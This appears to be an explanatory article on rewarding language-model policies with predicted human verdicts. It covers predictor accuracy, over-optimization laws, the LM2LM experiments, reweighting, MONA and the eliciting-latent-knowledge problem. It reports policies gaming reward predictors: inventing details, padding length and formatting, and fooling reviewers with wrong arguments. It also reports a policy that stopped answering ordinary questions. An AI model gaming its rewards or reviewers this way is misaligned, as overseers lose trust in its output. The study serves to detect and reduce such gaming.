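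The reviewers' own inconsistency limits how accurately a model can predict their verdicts. In experiments at another conference, NeurIPS, two committees judged the same papers, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. From those results, Konan and colleagues roughly estimate that a perfect predictor would be right on 80% of a balanced set.

All the models were close to chance on papers with middling ratings, but the trained model did well on those with very high or very low ratings. It was at least 70% confident on about a third of the ICLR papers, and it was right on nearly 80% of these. At the conference's real acceptance rate, however, only 47% of the papers it predicted would be accepted were. Performance fell sharply between the 2025 and 2026 papers, and the researchers expect any such predictor to need regular retraining. The model reached 77.5% accuracy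 on a second collection, but papers there were labeled "rejected" only because they were in a conference's format and did not appear in its proceedings.

Early human judgments would help a great deal if they were available. In *Decoupling Scores and Text* (2026), a simple classifier predicted ICLR decisions from reviewers' numerical ratings with 90% accuracy, and GPT-5 reached 86% from the same ratings. GPT-5 reached 74% from the text of the initial reviews alone. These figures are not directly comparable with those in *PaperScorer*, which used different papers. By the time the ratings exist, however, reviewers have already done most of the time-consuming work.

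Replication is harder to predict, and here the slow verdict comes from an experiment. In a contest run by the Center for Open Science, an American research organisation, teams gave each published claim a score from 0 to 1 for its chance of replicating. *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that none of the ten teams in the first round beat a Brier score of 0.25 on 132 claims. In the second round, the best model from each of 15 teams did so on 130 new claims. Median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%, as *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports. According to the organisers' account of the second round, claims that failed to replicate still received scores that were too high.

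People have done better on related material. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* reports that two methods of collecting human forecasts had success rates of 76% and 78%, while none of three automated methods was consistently effective. Those automated systems had learned to predict experts' assessments, and *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* reports that they matched the experts' judgments modestly well but could not separate claims that replicated from claims that did not. A verdict predictor that learned mostly from quick human scores could fail in the same way, by reproducing the scores without learning what the slow review finds. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) offers little reassurance, because its promising results from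 simulated participants cover only 14 studies.

Language models seem better at predicting the results of some other experiments. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured ones and were at least as accurate as human forecasts. In the natural sciences, however, *SciPredict* (2026) found serious gaps in models' accuracy and calibration.

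*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence for training with few verdicts. The researchers asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much a proposed change would improve an AI system, without running the experiment. The 2,653 past experiments had taken about 172,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, or roughly 65 hours each. The researchers scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and measured orders agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

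Without past results in its prompt, the model's rank correlation averaged 0.51 across five settings. Adding records of earlier experiments from the same setting raised the average to 0.77. Two standard statistical methods that used the same records averaged about 0.56 and 0.60. In one setting with only 34 past experiments, the model's correlation still rose from 0.48 to 0.62.

Records from other settings also helped, but less. Across five settings where the model saw no local results, they raised its average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73, while the statistical methods fell to 0.36 and 0.25. For example, changes to a particular training method had mostly helped elsewhere, so the nearest-neighbour method predicted an improvement of 0.018. But the target system already used that method, and the change made it worse by 0.036. The language model, which had read the system's description, predicted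 a loss of 0.035 even without the records. These results suggest that verdicts on database arguments could help a predictor judge arguments about another topic, such as file storage, but nobody in this study reviewed arguments, and each experiment had a single numerical result.

*MLE-World* (2026) trains a model to predict what a machine-learning program will output. The model's predictions matched the real runs more often when it was more confident. Its developers kept failed runs in the training data because a model that learns only from successful ones is least accurate on faulty programs. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses predicted outcomes as training rewards and adds a few real results to the predictor's records during training.

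In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims rated by PolitiFact, whose verdicts the 2018 study also used. There were six possible verdicts, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The models were scored by macro F1, which combines how often a model is right when it uses a label with how many of the claims with that label it finds, averaged over the labels. Given only the claim, the standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Random guessing would score about 0.17 if the labels were equally common.

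With summaries of PolitiFact articles in the prompt, the best score was 0.90. But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the database usually supplied the article about the claim being checked. The result therefore shows that models can use a finished review, which a verdict predictor normally won't have. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), GPT-4o was right about 73% of the claims it judged true or false, but it gave no verdict on 43% of the 61,514 claims. Missing verdicts are a problem for training, which needs a score for every answer, including the hard ones.

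No policy was training against the predictor in any of these accuracy tests, and accuracy can fall once one does.

### Scoring at once or reasoning first

A developer can build the predictor in two ways. One is a fast scoring head, a small extra layer on a language model that turns the model's internal representation of the question and answer into a number. The model reads the text once and returns *f*. Konan and colleagues obtained a similar result without an extra layer, by comparing the probabilities the model gave to "Accept" and "Reject" as its next word. The other way is to have the model write out an analysis before it gives a score.

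Reasoning takes much more computation. The large general-purpose models in *PaperScorer* typically wrote about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per paper. At that length, scoring the 5.3 million answers in DeepSeek-AI's first training run would take more than ten billion tokens. A fast head also gives a probability directly, whereas a reasoning model may reach "pass" in its analysis and then report a number that merely agrees with it. Engineers can run the reasoning model several times and count the passes, but eight runs take eight times as much computation and can give only nine different scores.

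So far, reasoning has brought little extra accuracy. Konan and colleagues trained one version of their image model to answer immediately and another to reason first, with a reward that depended mostly on whether the final decision was right. The immediate version was 68.3% accurate on ICLR papers, and the reasoning version 55.0%. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning long chains of reasoning from a single noisy accept-or-reject signal. The result comes from one training recipe on a fairly small model, so it doesn't show that reasoning is harmful in general.

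In one of their settings, Wang, Liu and colleagues found that raising Claude Opus 5 from the lowest reasoning effort to the highest improved its rank correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while keeping the effort low and supplying past results improved it to 0.89. The same pattern held across 13 language models, where the weakest model with past results did better than the strongest without them. DeVerna and colleagues likewise found that reasoning added little to fact-checking.

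These tasks depend heavily on facts outside the text, such as the results of earlier experiments or a politician's voting record, which a model cannot work out just by thinking longer. In contrast, careful reasoning about the database argument could expose its flaw. A reasoning predictor may have an advantage on verdicts of that kind, but none of these studies tested this.

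## Rewarding the policy with predicted verdicts

In an accuracy test, the answers stay the same whatever score the predictor gives them. Once training uses predicted verdicts as rewards, the policy writes more of whatever scores well, including answers that the predictor overrates. The predictor then has to score a different mixture of answers, which its own mistakes have helped to produce.

One line of arithmetic separates real improvement from exploited error. Averaged over the answers that the policy currently writes,

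average v = average f + average (v − f)

The left side is the true value, meaning the verdicts slow reviews would give these answers. The first term on the right is the reward, and the second is the prediction error, which is negative when the predictor scores the answers too high. Training raises the first term because the training program has *f* for every answer. It has *v* for almost none of them, so it cannot distinguish updates that improve the arguments from updates that only exploit errors in the predictor.

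Suppose that at the start of training, half of the policy's database arguments would pass a slow review and the predictor gives them 0.5 on average. The error term is zero. A few hundred updates later, the average predicted verdict is 0.8, but only 55% of the arguments would pass. The reward has risen by 0.30 and the true value by 0.05, so the error term is now −0.25. An engineer who watches only the reward can't tell this run from one where 80% would pass. A calibration check from before training doesn't help, because it measured the error on answers from the first version of the policy.

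### Selecting on a noisy score

The simplest way to optimize a prediction is to write many answers and keep the one with the highest predicted score, *f*. Suppose the slow review gives a score instead of a pass or fail, and these scores are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The predictor returns the true score plus an independent, normally distributed error with an average of 0 and a variance of 0.25. The policy writes 100 answers, and the program keeps the one with the highest *f*.

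1. The variance of *f* is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so its standard deviation is about 1.118.
2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average, so the winning answer has a predicted score of about 2.51 × 1.118 = 2.80.
3. The true score accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in *f*. The expected true score of the winner is therefore 0.8 × 2.80, or about 2.24.

The predictor is right on average across the 100 answers, but it overrates the highest-scoring one by 0.56, because a high score is partly due to error in the answer's favor. The same calculation works for other numbers of answers.

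| Answers to choose from | Predicted score of the winner | Its expected true score | True score with a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 4.31 | 3.44 | 3.85 |

The overstatement and the true score both grow with the number of answers, and the true score stays at about 89% of what a perfect predictor would achieve. With this kind of error, the answers will keep improving however hard a developer optimizes.

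True quality collapses only if the error grows as the policy changes. The example rules this out by assuming the error has the same spread for every answer, however unusual. But a learned predictor is usually most accurate on answers like those in its training data, and optimization moves the policy away from those answers.

### Experiments on over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with a model in place of human judges. A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the gold reward, which stood in for true quality, and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. When the researchers optimized a policy against one of these smaller models, that model's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

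They described the gold reward as a function of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values. When the program picks the best of *n* answers,

gold reward = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning the formula is d(α − β log d). The constant α sets the early gain and β the later loss. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-*n* gold reward peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, and it is back to zero when *d* is 5. The researchers fitted their best-of-*n* formula on up to 1,000 answers per question and then checked that it still held for 60,000.

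Gao and colleagues link part of the shortfall in α to the selection effect in the table above. They think β comes mostly from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

Larger reward models and more labels both reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting 2,000 labels from five-hour reviews would take 10,000 hours. Predictors that start from a stronger language model may need far fewer labels, but one trained on a few dozen verdicts may not stay accurate under heavy optimization.

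*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later examined how much optimization a given number of labels can support. The study used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and measured the highest gold reward that best-of-*n* selection could reach with each reward model. This peak grew roughly as √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward models, this formula explained 99% of the variation in the peak, compared with 57% for a straight line in *M*, though log *M* fitted almost as well. The peak followed the same pattern when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels.

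By that formula, going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises the peak by only about 15%. Their theory also implies that optimization should stop at a KL divergence proportional to log M. Stopping earlier wastes some of the labels, and continuing longer risks over-optimization.

This may be less discouraging for anyone paying for slow reviews than it sounds, because the theory assumes that somebody chooses the comparisons in advance, without knowing which answers the policy will come to favour. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection, which includes recalibration, for future work. They also studied selection among answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy by reinforcement learning.

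Using the formula, Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting training into *k* equal stages and retraining the reward model before each one would increase the gold reward by β × d × log k. Retraining would recover some of the loss from unfamiliar answers, but none of the loss from selecting on noise. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage, which they did not test.

### Why the order within a group matters

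In the DeepSeek-AI recipe, the training program compares each answer with the others in its group, so an error that is equal for the whole group cancels out. For example, if the policy writes four database arguments whose true chances of passing are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, adding the same error to all four doesn't change the differences between them.

| Predictor | Scores for the four arguments | Average squared error | Which arguments training encourages |
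|---|---|---|---|
| Too generous | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.09 | The better two |
| Nearly right, wrong order | 0.48, 0.46, 0.44, 0.42 | 0.018 | The worse two |

The second predictor has a fifth of the first one's squared error, but it trains the policy in the wrong direction. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes this worse, because it turns a prediction 0.03 above the group average into an advantage of +1.3. A developer can subtract the average without dividing, so that small differences have small effects.

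For this reason, a useful test of a predictor during training is its pairwise ranking accuracy, the share of pairs of answers to the same question that it ranks correctly. Random guessing scores 0.5. Rescaling the scores, as temperature scaling does, cannot improve this accuracy because it keeps the scores in the same order. One method, WMRL, rescales a model's predictions at every training step to match real results. This can bring the average reward closer to the truth, but a wrong argument that had the highest score in its group will still have it.

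Absolute accuracy still matters to the engineers, who need to know whether 55% or 80% of the arguments would pass before they decide to stop training or use the policy.

### Training on predicted experiments

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* is the closest demonstration of the whole loop. The policy proposes a change to how a small language model is trained, such as a different learning-rate schedule. The slow review is an experiment, with no human judge, in which the small model is trained with the change and compared with a reference version. The verdict is the measured gain.

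One such experiment can take about 45 hours on a high-end chip. The researchers estimate that a reinforcement-learning run with 25,600 proposals would cost over $16 million if somebody had to test each one at that price. Their system, LM2LM, pays for predictions instead:

1. **Starting records.** The researchers carried out 100 experiments on 40 training tasks, each with its own model design, model size and amount of training text.
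2. **Prediction.** GPT-6-sol reads the records in its prompt and predicts the gain from a new proposal. Nobody retrains it.
3. **Reward.** The policy, Qwen3.8-27B, writes eight proposals for each situation and receives the predicted gains as rewards. The program puts gains from different tasks on a common scale and caps extreme values. It adds a small bonus for directions that few other proposals in the group take, and it marks down repeated and unworkable proposals.
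4. **Real runs.** After steps 16, 40 and 64, training stops while another AI system carries out 31, 38 and 31 of the current policy's highest-rated proposals. The measured gains go into the predictor's prompt, and training continues to step 96.

Training used about 24,600 scored proposals, so the audit of 100 extra experiments covered roughly one in 250. All 200 experiments took about 2,760 chip-hours. At the same average cost per run, testing every proposal would have cost about $4.8 million. The 200 experiments and the predictions cost $40,100 together, and training the policy added $16,100.

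The researchers then tested the policy on 78 new situations from ten tasks that it had not trained on. They carried out four proposals for each situation and measured the real gains. Sixty situations involved ordinary (autoregressive) models, which write one token after another, and 18 involved diffusion models, which fill in hidden text in stages. The two columns of gains have different units, so gains can only be compared within a column.

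| Who wrote the proposals | Average gain, autoregressive | Proposals that made the model worse, autoregressive | Average gain, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.94 | 70.4% | −4.18 |
| The same model with 300 real results in its prompt | 4.04 | 40.8% | 4.03 |
| GPT-6-sol | 6.51 | 52.5% | 1.98 |
| GPT-6-sol with 300 real results in its prompt | 6.15 | 29.6% | 4.94 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after LM2LM training | 17.06 | 39.2% | 7.10 |

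The trained policy therefore beat the model that had supplied its rewards, even when that model was given more real results. The total cost was also slightly lower, at $56,100 compared with $60,000 for the 300 experiments. In a separate test, the researchers removed the Qwen3 family of models from all the training data. The policy averaged 53.72 on that family, while GPT-6-sol with past results averaged 21.63.

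Gains varied widely between families. About four-fifths of the total autoregressive gain came from the 12 Qwen3 situations. Without them, the average falls to 4.42, still above the best alternative at 3.09. On another family, NanoChat, the policy's proposals made the models slightly worse on average.

### What happened to the predictor that stayed fixed

To see what the real experiments contributed, the researchers trained a second policy whose predictor kept its first 100 records throughout. They extended both training runs to 128 steps, adding a fourth round of real experiments to the recalibrated run, and measured how well each predictor ranked its own policy's proposals.

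The fixed predictor ranked 72% of pairs correctly at step 16 but only 37% at step 128, which is worse than guessing. The recalibrated predictor ranked 61% correctly at step 128. Among the proposals that the fixed predictor's scores encouraged, the share that were actually below their group's average rose from 18% to 55%. The gap between predicted and real rewards also widened, reaching about 2.0 at step 96 on a scale capped at −6 and 6, compared with 0.85 with recalibration.

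The predictor had the same records and the same model as at the start, so a score of 0.37 does not mean that it had lost its general knowledge. The policy had moved towards proposals that this predictor overrated, and a high score from it had become a sign of a bad proposal.

The two policies wrote different proposals, which could explain some of the difference in accuracy. To check this, the researchers had the predictor rescore the recalibrated policy's proposals from step 96 using only the first 100 records. Accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.46, so the new records had improved the predictor's accuracy.

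For example, one proposal changed how much text a NanoChat model processes before each update. The first 100 records contained nothing about this change, and the predictor gave it a reward of +0.7 to +1.25, while its real reward was about −1.46. With the fixed predictor, the share of NanoChat proposals that included the change grew from about 30% to 79% by step 64. In the recalibrated run, the first round of experiments tested the change seven times, and it made the model worse in five. The predictor then gave it −1.66, and its share fell to 8% by step 64.

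An accuracy of 0.61 still leaves about four pairs in ten in the wrong order, yet the policy improved a great deal. Scattered errors probably matter less than the NanoChat error, which always pushed the policy the same way, because they push it in different directions from one group to the next.

### Which results the predictor needs

The researchers also compared ways of spending the same 200 experiments. All three versions trained for 96 steps.

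| Records behind the predictions | Average gain, autoregressive |
|---|---|
| 100 at the start, then 100 of the current policy's highest-rated proposals | 17.06 |
| 200 at the start, none later | 14.76 |
| 100 at the start, then 100 of the current policy's proposals chosen at random | 10.84 |

Surprisingly, random results from the current policy did worse than results collected before training. The researchers trace this partly to one misleading experiment. In the first random batch, a change to how OLMo-3 models process text happened to improve its training task by 1.43%. The predictor began to reward the change, and by step 96 it made up 53% of the proposals on new OLMo-3 tasks, where it hurt results. The average gain on OLMo-3 tasks fell from 7.39 to −6.37. These tasks supplied 29 of the 60 test situations, so the drop is large enough to explain the whole difference between 17.06 and 10.84.

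The comparison is therefore weak evidence about random selection in general, but it does show how much damage one unrepresentative result can do when the predictor has only a couple of hundred results. Testing the highest-rated proposals catches errors that training would otherwise reinforce, although only a random sample can estimate the policy's average error.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to collect results from the current policy. Under certain conditions, the update that raises the policy's reward also raises the reward model's loss, so ordinary training produces the hard examples that the reward model most needs. But optimization can also drive the policy away from answers that the predictor wrongly marks down, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) points out that samples from the optimized policy alone miss these errors.

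Another approach is to train a separate model to forecast the error term. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for simulated robots in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, using 32,000 pairs of a predicted video and a real execution of the same actions. One model scored the predicted video. A second, the auditor, learned to recognise cases where the score was high but the real execution was poor. They replaced an existing training example with a new sequence of actions only if the new sequence's predicted score was clearly higher and the auditor rated the risk low.

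Robots trained on the resulting examples succeeded in 76.25% of attempts, 3 percentage points more than those trained on the existing examples. The auditor accounted for about half of that gain. The scoring model ranked only 58% of pairs correctly. Kong and colleagues used the scores once, to choose examples for the robot to imitate, so no policy was trained against their auditor.

### From measured experiments to human verdicts

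LM2LM shows that a predictor with a few hundred slow results can guide reinforcement learning if it keeps receiving new ones. Applying this to human review requires several further assumptions. Repeated training runs of the same reference model gave nearly identical results, whereas the two NeurIPS committees often disagreed about the same paper. Each experiment also returned a precise number, while a verdict on a database argument may be only pass or fail. Finally, a well-written argument may persuade a tired reviewer, whereas a proposal's wording has no effect on the result of a training run. If a reviewer is persuaded this way during an audit, the argument passes and recalibration teaches the predictor to reward the same persuasion.

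The delay would be longer too. The experiments in LM2LM took less than two hours each on average, and a round would have taken at most about three days even if they were run one at a time. That made it practical to pause training and wait. A developer with enough reviewers and two-day reviews could do the same, since three pauses would add six days. If each review took two months, three pauses would add half a year.

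If the developer kept training while the reviewers worked, the verdicts would apply to an older version of the policy. In the NanoChat case, suppose the results from step 16 had returned only at step 64. The run with the fixed predictor suggests that by then 79% of the policy's NanoChat proposals would have contained the harmful change.

Even a quick correction takes time to change the policy's behavior. In the recalibrated run, the harmful change's share kept rising after the experiments at step 16 and reached 45% at step 24 before falling. When the experiments were chosen at random, the first round missed the harmful change. The second round caught it after step 40, but its share still reached 80% at step 48.

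### Reweighting old verdicts

When new verdicts are too slow or too expensive, engineers can try to get more out of the old ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model on the original labels but give more weight to answers that the current policy is more likely to write. For a single answer *y* to question *x*, the weight is

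w = (probability that the current policy writes y) / (probability that the old policy wrote y)

For pairs of answers, the weight is the product of the two answers' ratios. Given enough data, minimizing the weighted error on old answers is equivalent to minimizing the unweighted error on current ones.

Reweighting can lose much of the information in the verdicts, as this invented example shows. A company has 200 verdicts on database arguments, four of which are on arguments that rely on a test program. Such arguments made up 2% of the old policy's output but make up 60% of the new policy's. Each of the four verdicts therefore gets a weight of 30 and each of the others about 0.4, so the four make up 60% of the total weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 200 reviews now carry about as much information as 11 equally weighted ones. If the old policy had never relied on test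 programs, there would be no verdicts on such arguments to reweight.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method with a gold reward model in place of human judges. They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples, without collecting new labels. On a summarization task, a one-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard training and 73.6% with their method. On a chatbot task, the gain for the same model was about 3 points.

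The reweighting may account for only part of the improvement. The method also changes the penalty that keeps the policy close to an earlier version of itself, so that the penalty measures distance from the most recent policy instead of the original one. In a test with one random seed, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons, the new penalty alone 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%. In their language-model experiments, the researchers also raised the weights to the power of 0.001 to keep them from varying too much. This turns a ratio of a million into about 1.01, so the old labels kept nearly equal weights.

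The method needs the probability that the old policy gave each labelled answer, so a developer who plans to use it should record these probabilities or keep a copy of each policy version that supplies answers for review.

### A forecast in place of the later outcome

Rewarding the policy with the forecast has one advantage over waiting for the real verdict, even if the delay did not matter. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", studies AI systems that take many steps towards a goal. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an early step for what happens later, so a system can learn to set up later cheating in ways that no overseer understands. MONA instead sets each step's reward at once, as any immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. A step whose purpose the overseer cannot see gets no extra reward, even if it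 would have helped. Predicted verdicts work similarly. If the reward were the actual verdict two months later, the policy could benefit from anything that influenced the reviewers in the meantime, while a reward of *f* is already fixed when the review begins. The policy can still write a single answer that the predictor overrates, and *MONA* accepts this trade-off on the grounds that single-step cheating is easier to address. The protection is also weaker once recalibration begins, since a verdict that the policy influenced would enter the predictor's records and raise the reward for similar answers later.

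## How the predictor can be gamed

A policy can earn more reward than its answers deserve in several ways, and a fix for one can do nothing for another. The predictor may overrate an answer that a slow review would fail. The predictor may forecast the review correctly while the answer fools the reviewers. Or the predicted verdict or the policy may have influenced the reviewers, so their judgment is no longer independent. The table shows what engineers would see in each case after auditing a flawed database argument that the predictor scored at 0.9.

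| What went wrong | Audit verdict | What the audit shows |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor overrated the argument | Fail | A large error |
| The argument fooled the reviewers, as predicted | Pass | Almost no error |
| The reviewers saw the 0.9 first and gave the argument the benefit of the doubt | Pass | Almost no error |

None of this requires a policy that intends to cheat, since training reinforces any high-scoring answer.

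### When a review would catch the error

Engineers cannot find the predictor's errors by studying the training record more closely. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for a simpler kind of training, in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer and never rejects a correct one. Two worlds could have the same checker, with every accepted answer correct in one and some accepted answers wrong in the other. The checker gives the same scores in both, so the policy goes through the same updates and leaves the same log of questions, answers, scores and probabilities. An alarm that uses only this log must therefore go off equally often in both worlds.

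The share of correct answers can even fall while the share accepted rises. Suppose every answer the checker rejects is wrong. If it accepts 60% of answers and a fifth of those are wrong, 48% of all answers are correct. If it later accepts 80% but 45% of those are wrong, only 44% are correct. The problem can also compound, because as wrong answers become a larger share of the accepted ones, they contribute more to the next update.

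Audits can reveal that the policy is gaming the predictor. Suppose engineers audit 40 database arguments that the predictor scored at about 0.8, and only 14 pass the full review. So few would almost never pass if the predictor were calibrated. The engineers notice that 24 of the arguments cite precise measurements, and that reviewers who looked for these measurements usually found that nobody had made them. Only 2 of those 24 pass, compared with 12 of the other 16. The predictor had learned from earlier verdicts that sound arguments tend to contain precise measurements, and the policy learned to supply them. Recalibration can correct the scores because the audit shows that they are too high and identifies the arguments responsible.

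Wang and colleagues measured errors of this kind in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They compare the policy to a firm and the reward model to its regulator, and they use the economists' word "rent" for reward that true quality does not back. They put the predicted reward and the gold reward on a common scale and calculated

unbacked share = 1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in predicted reward)

A share of 0 means all of the gain is real, 1 means none of it is, and anything above 1 means quality fell. In the earlier example, the average predicted verdict rose by 0.30 and the true pass rate by 0.05, so the share is 0.83.

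The policies and reward models came from two families of small open models, Qwen and Llama, and the researchers trained each combination three times. The gold reward was the average of two larger reward models. The researchers picked a Qwen and a Llama reward model that were equally accurate, each agreeing with the gold reward on 79.8% of comparisons it had not trained on.

They then tested the trained policies with two sets of 300 questions. One set asked about studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist, where the honest answer is that the policy cannot verify them. The other asked ordinary factual questions.

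| Policy | Reward model | Unbacked share of the gain | Invented details about nonexistent things | Left ordinary questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | None | – | 83% | 10% |
| Llama, before training | None | – | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 97% | 10% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 30% | 98% |

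Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in predicted reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. In one Qwen run with the Qwen reward model, gold reward peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed level, while the unmatched share grew from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at the end. The researchers think quality did not collapse because a penalty kept the policy close to its starting point.

The two reward models were equally accurate, but they pushed the policies in opposite directions. Neither could check facts. Before training, the Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty. Policies trained on it invented details almost every time, though this was already common before training. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and policies trained on it typically explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one.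 They invented less, but they also answered fewer ordinary questions correctly, and the Llama policy's share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%. Comparing only the reward models' accuracy would not have warned a developer of either result.

Training does not seem to amplify errors that the reward model merely fails to penalize. When a question suggested a wrong answer, policies often went along with it. Both reward models scored these responses about the same as others, although the gold reward scored them 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Agreement with the wrong suggestion did not become noticeably more common during training, presumably because it brought no extra reward. This suggests that engineers building a verdict predictor should look for features that raise the score without improving the answer before they look for flaws that leave the score unchanged.

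Wang and colleagues looked for such features by writing programs that each removed one habit from an answer, such as formatting or a list of outside resources, and kept the rest word for word. They then scored the answer again. Formatting accounted for 35% of the unbacked gain when both models were Qwen, but for at most 4% with the Llama reward model. All the edits together explained only 6% to 30% of the unbacked gain. Length accounted for 14% to 30%, by a rougher estimate that overlaps with formatting. Much of the unbacked gain therefore came from the content of the answers, which simple programs like these cannot edit out.

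Formatting also increased in larger public models. In three series of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it became 15 to 24 percentage points more common during preference training. It then stayed level in the last stage of training, which uses automatically checkable rewards instead of a reward model.

### Remedies for the predictor's own errors

Among the remedies that do not involve audits, giving the predictor more training data helped most. Wang and colleagues had each policy write 64 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest. The average unbacked share was 0.42 with reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons, 0.25 with 20,000 and 0.17 with 80,000. These figures come from selecting answers, not from training the policy, so they do not show how much data would be enough under reinforcement learning.

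If each comparison needs one five-hour review, going from 5,000 comparisons to 80,000 would take 375,000 more hours. So a predictor for database arguments will probably have to improve through a stronger starting model and access to the facts reviewers use, such as the database's source code.

A predictor built on the same base model as the policy could also share its blind spots. In the testbed, a reward model scored answers from its own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high. But this bonus was present from the start, and policies did not gain more from exploiting a related reward model than an unrelated one.

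Two common remedies did worse than leaving the reward unchanged. The researchers tested them with the Qwen policy and reward model, and had two Gemma 4 language models compare the final policy's answers with the starting policy's on 300 questions.

| Reward | Judges preferred the trained policy | Unbacked share | Gold reward | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 66.6% | 0.41 | 1.67 | 424 |
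| Reward model with a length penalty | 60.4% | 0.60 | 1.27 | 152 |
| Lower score of two reward models | 61.4% | 0.22 | 1.78 | 728 |

Longer answers did tend to earn more unbacked reward. In a pilot of 150 steps, the chosen length penalty kept answers near their original length, at 230 tokens compared with 240. But over 600 steps it shortened them to 152 tokens, and quality fell by every measure. Penalizing a symptom gives the policy a new target, and the easiest way to reach it may be to leave out something useful.

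A simple ensemble takes the lower of two reward models' scores. This should help when the models make different mistakes, because an answer then has to score well on both. The ensemble cut the unbacked share roughly in half, and the gold reward was slightly higher than without it, but answers grew much longer and the judges liked them less. This may be because both reward models overrated length, since policies trained on either one had written longer answers. Each remedy had only two training runs, and the ensemble's runs differed considerably, so these results are a reason for caution about ensembles and penalties but not conclusive.

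The whole testbed is limited because no person reviewed the answers, quickly or slowly. The gold standard is a pair of reward models, which preferred the same answer in 91.4% of test pairs. The Gemma judges agreed with the gold reward on about 86% of pairs, and Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed on 87% of the pairs for which it reached a decision. This broad agreement makes the main findings more credible, but if all of these models overrate the same kind of answer, the unbacked share is too low. The results describe how a policy exploits a weaker model's imitation of a stronger one, but not how it would exploit a predictor of human verdicts.

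### When the answer fools the reviewers too

A perfectly accurate predictor can still reward wrong answers if they would pass the slow review. Suppose that before training, 50 of every 100 database arguments are correct. Two-day reviewers pass all 50 and 15 of the 50 wrong ones, so 65 pass. After training, 52 are correct, and the wrong ones have become more convincing. Reviewers now pass all 52 and 36 of the 48 wrong ones, so 88 pass.

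With a good predictor, the average reward rises from 0.65 to 0.88, and audits confirm both figures, but the share of correct arguments rises by only 0.02. Moya and colleagues' argument about the two worlds applies here too, with the reviewers in place of the checker. A record of verdicts cannot show which of the passed arguments are wrong, however many audits it contains. Identifying them takes a better source of truth, such as a longer review or a database that actually loses a record.

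*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best-known analysis of this danger. It describes an AI that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program that picks actions whose predicted pictures look good to people. In its example, as retold in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), a vault holds a diamond. In one future, the diamond stays there. In another, a thief takes it and puts a screen in front of the camera so that the picture looks the same. A system that predicts only the picture makes the same prediction for both futures, so a program that chooses by the picture has no basis for avoiding the theft.

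The predictor may still represent the difference internally, because predicting the picture requires a good model of the vault, the thief and the camera. The open problem is how to get that information out. The obvious approach is to train another model, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state. But two different kinds of reporter could do well in this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor represents into words. A human simulator works out what a person looking at the picture would believe and gives that as its answer. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that the training does not favor the truth over whatever the questioner thinks is true.

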